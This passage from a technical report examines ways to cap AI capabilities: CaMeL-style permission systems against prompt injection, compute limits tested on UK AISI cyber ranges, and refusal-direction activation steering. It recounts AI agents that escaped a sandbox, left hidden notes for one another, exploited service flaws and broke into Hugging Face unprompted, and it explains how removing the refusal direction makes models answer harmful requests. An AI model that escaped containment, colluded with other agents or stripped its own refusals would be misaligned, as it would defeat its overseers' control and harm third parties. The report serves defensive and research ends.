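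address = ask_reader("Find the accountant's email address", budget)
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the budget file and attaches labels that record where the file came from and who may read it. In CaMeL, these labels are called "capabilities", an old computer security term unrelated to a model's abilities.

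On the second line, the interpreter passes the budget to a reading model, which has no tools and returns an email address. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the file, and the planning model never sees the address.

Before running the third line, the interpreter applies the operator's policy for sending email. A policy is a small piece of code that allows or denies a call after checking its details and their labels. One sensible policy would allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Under that policy, the interpreter would send the budget if the accountant has access to the shared folder.

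Now suppose an outsider has added a line to the budget telling AI systems to send the budget and the user's passwords to a different address. The planning model never reads that line, so it cannot add a step that looks up passwords. The reading model may follow the line and return the outsider's address. The interpreter then refuses the call because the recipient has no right to read the budget. Without that policy, the budget would have gone to the outsider, because separating the two models protects the list of steps but not the details that go into each step.

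### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the guarantee that an agent can only follow a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Hostile data may affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL provides this guarantee and also enforces the operator's policies on every tool call. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works and that the tool descriptions are accurate. It does not ensure that the reading model's output is true, so a hostile document can still cause a false summary.

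The guarantee also does not restrict the user. The planning model treats the user's request as trusted and turns it into a program. If the user asks the agent to send a threatening letter to everyone in an address book, the separation between the two models will not prevent it. The planning model's refusal training might prevent it, as might a policy that applies to users as well as outsiders.

Nikolaou and colleagues produced a mild case of this in a simulated security team. The user's prompt told the agent to skip the required approval and immediately cut a computer off the network. The resulting plan broke the team's rules at the user's request, and a simplified version of CaMeL, which tracked only untrusted data, allowed it.

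A capability ceiling has to hold against users, so the most useful part of CaMeL here is the interpreter, which lets the operator enforce rules outside the model on every call, whoever wrote the request. Odersky and colleagues built a similar system, TACIT, and tested it on hostile users. The agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala, and before anything runs, the compiler rejects any program that could send confidential data to a forbidden destination. In eleven test requests, the user either asked for secrets outright or posed as an authority. Without the protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two cases and MiniMax M2.5 in eight. With it, neither model revealed any. Eleven requests is a small sample, but the compiler applies the same rule to every program, so the protection does not depend on how well a developer trained the model to refuse.

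### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of 97 harmless office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with 35 attack goals that testers can plant in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Ma and Schmid (2026) found a larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL for *SecureClaw*. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In their main comparison, which did not include CaMeL, an undefended agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini finished 70.1% of the harmless tasks, and 31.5% of the attacks against it succeeded. A weak planning model may explain much of CaMeL's poor score, because it has to write a working program for data it has not seen.

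Results from stronger models support this explanation. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL's guarantee fails when agents call other agents, because untrusted data in one agent can become part of the instruction to the next, whose planning model then treats it as a trusted request. A successor, multi-CaMeL, passes such data through a separate channel that the next planning model cannot read. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without any defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered the score by another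 3.2 points.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are evidently too weak to test the best models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model in a large trial. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

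Two other defences give up less usefulness but let a few attacks through. Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against fixed rules. According to figures that Singh and Srinivasa cite, it cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completed harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Ma and Schmid's system, SecureClaw, keeps confidential data outside the agent and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. A separate program carries out each approved action, and any change to the request after approval voids the approval. SecureClaw cut successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completed harmless tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

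### Where narrow permissions break down

A policy for sending email is easy to write because the tool does one thing. It is harder to write one for a shell, the program that runs typed commands, because a shell can do almost anything the computer can. An allowlist of commands helps, but a permitted command may start another program or run whatever code a project contains. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT's guarantee ends when an agent starts an outside program, and that only the allowlist limits what happens next.

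Browsers and desktop software raise a similar problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) observes that a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. A rule about clicks therefore has no fixed meaning. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that use this software by having the planning model write branches in advance for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, against about five on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without the restriction. An attacker could still deceive the model that reads the screen and steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan.

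Even narrow permissions can combine into an ability that nobody meant to grant. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. With no network access, the agent did no harm under attack, but it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it could not upload anything. They then let software outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved address. The uploads worked, but under attack the agent also sent secrets to that address, because the rule checked only a message's destination and not its contents.

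Checking the contents helped, but each method had a drawback. A filter for known secrets let all the harmless work through but missed two attacks in which the secret took a slightly different form. A stricter rule that allowed only an exact, pre-approved text stopped both attacks in a small follow-up, but it also rejected harmless reports with different formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted those reports and still stopped the attacks. This worked because the operator knew beforehand what the report should contain, which is rarely true of ordinary email. An agent that keeps notes between sessions is even harder to limit, since it can combine steps it took weeks apart.

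Tool limits also do not restrict what a model tells its user, so the user can launch an attack that the model could only write. Permissions can therefore enforce a ceiling on tasks that the system itself has to carry out, such as moving money from a company's account. They do little when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. For those tasks, an operator needs classifiers or a change to the model.

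Odersky and colleagues note that systems like CaMeL also lose the labels they use to track a value when it enters the model's conversation as plain text. TACIT avoids this by showing the agent only a placeholder and sending the real text straight to the user's screen.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any user asking them to. The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and some went looking for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so containment depended heavily on isolation.

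Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. It could install software through an internal package service, which could reach the internet to download packages. Many agents shared one credential for this service.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package service. The shared credential let them write files there, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now share their discoveries. Later that month, they used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and in June they used another to gain administrator rights.

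A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the test but saw no need to stop it. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests two days later. By July 8, the agents had found another way out. Over the following days they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20.

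The block on direct connections worked, but the agents got around it through a service that could reach the internet on their behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The permissions were also wider than the job required, since an agent that installs software needs to read from a package service but has no obvious need to write to it.

OpenAI first removed the package service from these sandboxes and cut off all their outbound network access. Its longer-term plan, published in August, runs high-risk code inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation and blocks both direct and indirect internet access. Automated attackers will test these barriers continually. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a new requirement to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Maundrill (2026)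 reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that work on Astra, a model then in development, would stay on hold until it had moved to the stricter environment.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. This makes the models less likely to try to break out, but it doesn't block any of the ways they could do so. OpenAI concluded in its report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and it now relies on several independent controls.

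### Checking a permission

The simplest check is to review which tools, credentials and network addresses the agent has. An outside auditor can do this without seeing the model's weights. But the review won't reveal unknown flaws in the services the agent may use. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. A review also goes out of date, because several small, apparently unrelated changes can open a gap weeks later.

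Logs show what agents did only if the logs record effects as well as decisions. A log may show that a guard blocked a request even though the same information left by another route. Singh and Srinivasa therefore planted a unique fake secret in each run, then checked what the receiving server got and which files had changed. In one set of runs, their detector still missed three leaks in which the secret had changed form. People also have to interpret logs correctly, as the June 27 alert showed.

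Formal checking can examine every path through a plan before the agent takes any action. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool, CaMeLoT, that converts CaMeL's plans into a mathematical model and tests them against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{isolate computer} \Rightarrow \text{approval given})$$

**AG** means "at every step of every possible path", so the rule forbids the agent from ever isolating a computer without earlier approval. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in this way. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment. In a scripted test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and the simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

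A proof of this kind covers the written rules and assumes that the tools behave as described. A proof that OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection would have been correct in July but would not have covered the package service.

Testers can also attack the permissions directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call, whether or not the model would have made it. A well-behaved model therefore can't hide weak permissions, and testers don't have to find a prompt that makes it misbehave. The test covers 609 task-and-attack combinations from AgentDojo, so it can find a badly written rule but not an unknown flaw in a service that the rules allow.

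## Inference compute limits: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Permissions control which tools an agent can use. An operator can also limit how much work the agent does with those tools by capping inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. A compute limit applies regardless of what the user asks for, so it avoids the classifier's problem of telling similar requests apart, but it also restricts harmless work along with harmful work.

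### What an operator can ration

When a coding agent works on a large program, a cap on output tokens (words or pieces of words) limits how much it can write in one reply. A reasoning effort setting influences how much it writes to itself before it answers, and a turn cap ends the run after a set number of replies. These restrict how far a single attempt can go. To restrict the number of attempts, the operator can cap how many agents run in parallel and how many requests an account may send in an hour or a day. A cap on total spending limits both the length and the number of attempts, since the user has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones.

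The effect of a token limit depends on which tokens the operator counts. An agent's software usually sends the model the history of the work at every turn, so the model reads far more than it writes. With 100,000 tokens of history, 300 turns use 30 million tokens, even if the model writes only a few lines each time. A cap on output alone would hardly restrict such an agent. The token budgets in AISI's experiments cover both input and output. AISI's agents also use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the history with a summary, so a run can continue long after its full history exceeds what the model can read at once.

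### Ten accounts, a hundred attempts

More compute allows a longer attempt or more attempts. In a longer attempt, the model can make a plan, test it, read the error message and try something else. This helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code. Repeated attempts help because the model may take a better approach when it starts again.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

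$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.02, ten attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Suppose an operator caps each account at ten attempts. One account fails with probability 0.817. A person with ten accounts fails only if all ten do, and 0.817¹⁰ is about 0.133, so the chance of success is 87% again. Someone who opens accounts until one succeeds will need five or six on average. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. It does very little if an account requires only an email address, but may help a lot if it requires proof of a company's identity.

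The calculation assumes that the person can recognise a success. A hacker can test each exploit on the target and discard the failures. Someone with a hundred protocols for making a toxin, two of them correct, can't tell which two without laboratory work, and one chosen at random still has a 2% chance of being right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models themselves gain from knowing whether they have succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 when software marked each answer right or wrong.

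Real attempts are seldom fully independent. The 2% might be an average over a hundred tasks, of which the model always solves two and never solves the other 98. Repeated attempts would then solve no more tasks. More generally, if *p* varies between tasks, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates the average result, because the curve flattens as *p* rises.

Attempts can also build on each other, and then the formula understates the risk. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model build on a different model's progress, which saved time and money. A person who carries the results of a stopped run into a new account is in effect continuing one long attempt.

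The chance of success also depends on how many tokens each attempt gets. If *p*(*b*) is the chance for an attempt with *b* tokens, splitting a total budget *B* into *k* equal attempts gives

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - p(B/k)\right)^k$$

Splitting a token budget across several runs gives more attempts but makes each one weaker. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budget, splitting raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, it raised the score only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and the ten short runs overtook the long one only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. The newest models gained the least from splitting, and on some benchmarks they did worse.

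A compute cap on each attempt is weak against tasks that a user can solve with a lucky short attempt. It is stronger where short attempts almost never succeed, because extra accounts then help only if the user can carry unfinished work between them. Breaking into a whole company network is a task of this kind, so AISI's simulated networks are a good test of compute caps.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

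A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. At first, AISI adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build custom networks with several operating systems and more realistic layouts.

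One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its designers placed weaknesses in the machines that an attacker can exploit in a chain of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The agent starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32.

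In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, published results from narrower hacking tasks. They had raised the usual limits 10 to 50 times, to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a roughly logarithmic relationship between the token budget *T* and the success rate *s*:

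$$s(T) \approx \alpha + \beta \log_2 T$$

β is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. As an illustration, AISI wrote that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so β would be about 5.4 points. At that rate, halving every user's budget would lower an attacker's success rate by only about five points, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a cap as a ceiling. The larger budgets were also cheap, as an attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

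In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit, so the test did not find the model's maximum. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems.

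AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview's average progress levelled off before 100 million tokens. A cap at that level would therefore have reduced its progress only slightly.

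AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many of the practices that experts recommend for defending a network, and nobody planted a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of OpenAI's Astra models had broken into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

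| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

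AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Turning off the safeguards makes the result more useful for judging a compute cap, because it shows what the budget alone allows. The other two conditions probably made the attack cheaper than it would be against a real company, where defenders might notice an intruder and cut it off long before the fifteenth hour. An attack on a similar but defended network could therefore cost much more than the $168 spent on this range, or fail.

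### A cap low enough to stop them

No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July. A cap just below that, covering all of a user's work on the task, would have prevented every complete takeover in those tests. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so the cap would allow about $25 of use.

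Some legitimate work would fit under this cap. Evaluators commonly give models up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, and when McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 30 million, the average score rose by just 0.3 points. But the cap would cut off longer projects, such as those in MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take a human engineer weeks, and a cap of 30 million would have stopped it after 3% of those tokens.

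No choice of number avoids this problem, because long attacks and long software projects use similar amounts of compute. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed. In both groups this number grew with the time *h* that a skilled person would need:

$$T_{\min} \propto h^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

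An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a token cap that stops an attack that would take a person 20 hours will also stop many programming jobs of the same length.

By the published figures, a five-hour limit on each run would have stopped all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy. It would also stop any job that a company leaves an agent to run overnight. A spending cap of $168, the median cost, would have stopped about half of the runs. If each account then had an even chance of success and the runs were independent, someone with two accounts would succeed 75% of the time, and someone with four would succeed 94% of the time.

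Some skilled attack work costs too little for any practical spending cap to prevent. GPT-5.5 decoded an unfamiliar program in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73 in API charges, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Digital Today reported that a human expert might need about 12 hours for the same task. To prevent this, an operator would have to cap customers' spending below $1.73 per task.

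Caps are even less suited to restricting dangerous knowledge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested reached nearly its best score within 16,000 tokens, and a budget of 10 million added only 0.3 points. If the same is true of questions about pathogens, a cap low enough to stop a model from answering them would make it useless for ordinary conversation.

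### How a fixed cap weakens

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend directly measures how quickly a fixed cap becomes less restrictive. At that pace, the longest attack a model can complete under the cap grows almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

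In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR also estimated rapid growth. The length of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured largely on software tasks, doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold in a year. This is weaker evidence about caps than AISI's figure because a model might complete longer tasks by using more tokens, which a cap would prevent.

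An operator could respond by tightening the cap. For the best models in AISI's July analysis, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million shortened the horizon from about 14 hours to about 2. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, new models would make up that sevenfold loss in about 13 months, even with every customer's allowance cut by 95%.

Part of the drift comes from models needing fewer tokens for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens to solve tasks within their reach on four of six benchmarks, with hacking tasks showing one of the two largest savings. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

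Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs cost much less at equal token prices. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A $300 spending cap would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs but fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A dollar cap also loosens whenever token prices fall, so a token cap holds a ceiling better, although it too loosens as models need fewer tokens.

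The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, however, finds that performance eventually stops rising with more tokens, and that the largest useful token budget grows as models improve. A fixed cap may therefore withhold a growing share of what new models can do. Even so, a fixed cap does not preserve the ceiling, which is an absolute level of ability, because new models can do more within the same cap than older ones could.

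### Cost and delay

Caps can be worthwhile even if they don't prevent an attack. If an attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker pays *c*/*p* per success on average. AISI and Irregular calculated this cost at different budgets for some of their hard tasks. It was high at small budgets because hardly any attempts succeeded. It fell as budgets grew, then eventually rose again because the extra tokens went into attempts that had already gone wrong. A cap well below the budget where the cost is lowest forces attackers to pay more per success, even if they have as many accounts as they want. That budget is a better basis for choosing a cap than a round number, but operators would have to find it again for every new model.

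A rate limit also gives monitors more time to detect an attack. If an attack needs 30 million tokens and each account may use 5 million a day, the attack takes six days on one account, and a monitor or human reviewer could notice it during that time. Without any limit, an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could start and finish overnight, while human reviewers are away. A legitimate project of the same size would still finish under a daily limit, only later, so a daily limit is easier on customers than a limit on the whole task.

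Operators can also set different limits for different customers. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes stricter refusals and monitoring that uses more context for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. Compute limits could also vary with risk, with a low limit for new accounts and a higher one for customers who have verified their identity and explained their work. Reviewers would then need to examine only the customers who ask for a higher limit.

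### Who counts the tokens

The provider of a closed model counts tokens on its own servers, which it has to do anyway to bill customers. Users cannot alter the count, and the provider can stop a run as soon as it reaches the limit. A regulator has to trust the provider's figures unless the provider can prove what software its servers are running.

Counting usage by person is much harder than counting it by account. A provider can look for shared payment details, network addresses or similar work across accounts, but careful users can avoid some of these links, and innocent colleagues may share them. A user can also use up an allowance at one company and then switch to another. Each provider would see only its own part of the work, and Sperisen and colleagues' result suggests that the second model could continue the first model's work.

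Resellers make the count even less reliable, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts and may not know who is using them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC in November attributed the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

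Providers can't limit inference compute for a model whose weights a user has downloaded. The user decides how long the model runs and pays only for hardware and electricity, or rents it from the cheapest host. In July, AISI found that the best open models it had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 for a run of 100 million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but its runs cost $1.19 each.

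GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32 and then stalled, so a cap on the best closed models still withheld capabilities that attackers could not get from these two models. If the lag stays the same, that protection will last for months, not years. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

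## Activation steering: the refusal direction and Anthropic's withdrawn hidden limits

A compute cap limits every long task, harmful or not. An operator who wants to weaken a model on one subject can instead modify its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using such methods on some customers' requests without notifying them, and it gave up the secrecy within two days.

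### Computing a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A list of *n* numbers is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point in one direction makes the model's text more cheerful, for instance, and moving it in another changes which language the text is in.

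To find a direction for refusal, a researcher collects a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *N* of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on each request *t*, records the activation *x*(*t*) at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} x(t)$$

Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each request and keeps what separates the two sets. The sets should therefore be alike apart from harmfulness. If all the harmful requests were about chemistry and all the harmless ones about cooking, *r* would partly point towards chemistry.

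Dividing *r* by its length gives a vector of length one, written r̂. An operator can then add the direction with a chosen strength α, or project it out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\text{addition: } x' = x + \alpha\,\hat r \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } x' = x - (\hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference *r* is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

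Adding r̂ with strength 5 to the harmless request at (3, 1) moves it to (6, 5), where one of the harmful requests was, so the later layers would treat the two alike. To remove the direction from the harmful request at (6, 5), the operator finds how far the point extends along r̂, which is 6 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.6. Subtracting 7.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r̂. Removal takes the harmless request at (3, 1) to the same point. In a real model, the two requests would still differ in thousands of other dimensions, so the model would still represent what each one was about but would lack the signal that led it to refuse.

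### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector at every layer for each of several token positions just before the reply. With 32 more instructions of each kind, they picked the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

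Adding the chosen vector at a single layer made every model refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction at all layers led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests to start answering them.

For six of the models, the researchers also measured how often removing the refusal direction led to harmful answers on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text.

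| Model | Harmful answers, unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 models still refused most requests with their default system prompt, but anyone with the weights can leave that prompt out too. The last column is therefore the relevant one for an open model.

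General ability hardly changed. Among the largest models of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on a test of school mathematics. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

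The particular models involved are now outdated. Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the finding might not extend to larger or proprietary models. They also did not know what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, with refusal following from that.

### More than one direction

Later research found a more complicated structure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones that each contain infinitely many directions capable of controlling refusal, and argued that researchers must consider nonlinear effects to distinguish separate mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different token positions. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

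That second result makes the choice of prompts important, because a vector computed from harmful and harmless requests may mix the two concepts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares requests that a model refused with requests that it didn't. It also reads the activation at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B, so settings that work for one model may not work for another.

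*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each has its own direction. Refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. When the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features that drive refusal, with smaller sets shaping the style of each kind.

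The shared core is a problem for an operator because it suggests that a vector taken from refusals on one subject would not limit refusal to that subject. The operator would need a separate way to recognise the subject.

### Conditional steering

Conditional steering adds a detector, such as a probe, which decides whether to apply the vector at all:

$$x' = x + g(x)\,\alpha\,\hat r$$

Here *g*(*x*) is 1 if the detector recognises the restricted topic and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate for any group of prompts then depends on three numbers. Let *d* be the share of the group that sets off the detector, *q* the share of those prompts that the steered model refuses, and *b* the share of the remaining prompts that the model would refuse anyway. The refusal rate is

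$$R = d\,q + (1-d)\,b$$

Suppose steering produces a refusal 90% of the time. If the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts and the model refuses 20% of the rest without steering, it refuses 86.5% of all harmful prompts. If the detector also flags 2% of harmless prompts and the model mistakenly refuses 1% of the rest, it refuses 2.8% of all harmless prompts. If every prompt were steered, it would refuse 90% of the harmless ones. Even if steering always produced a refusal, the model would refuse only 96% of harmful prompts, because stronger steering has no effect on prompts the detector misses.

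The detector therefore matters more than the steering vector, and detectors of this kind make mistakes. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues describe an experiment by Yunis and colleagues (2024) that restricted models to a narrow set of tasks. Probes were good at rejecting requests outside the permitted set but also tended to reject more of the permitted ones.

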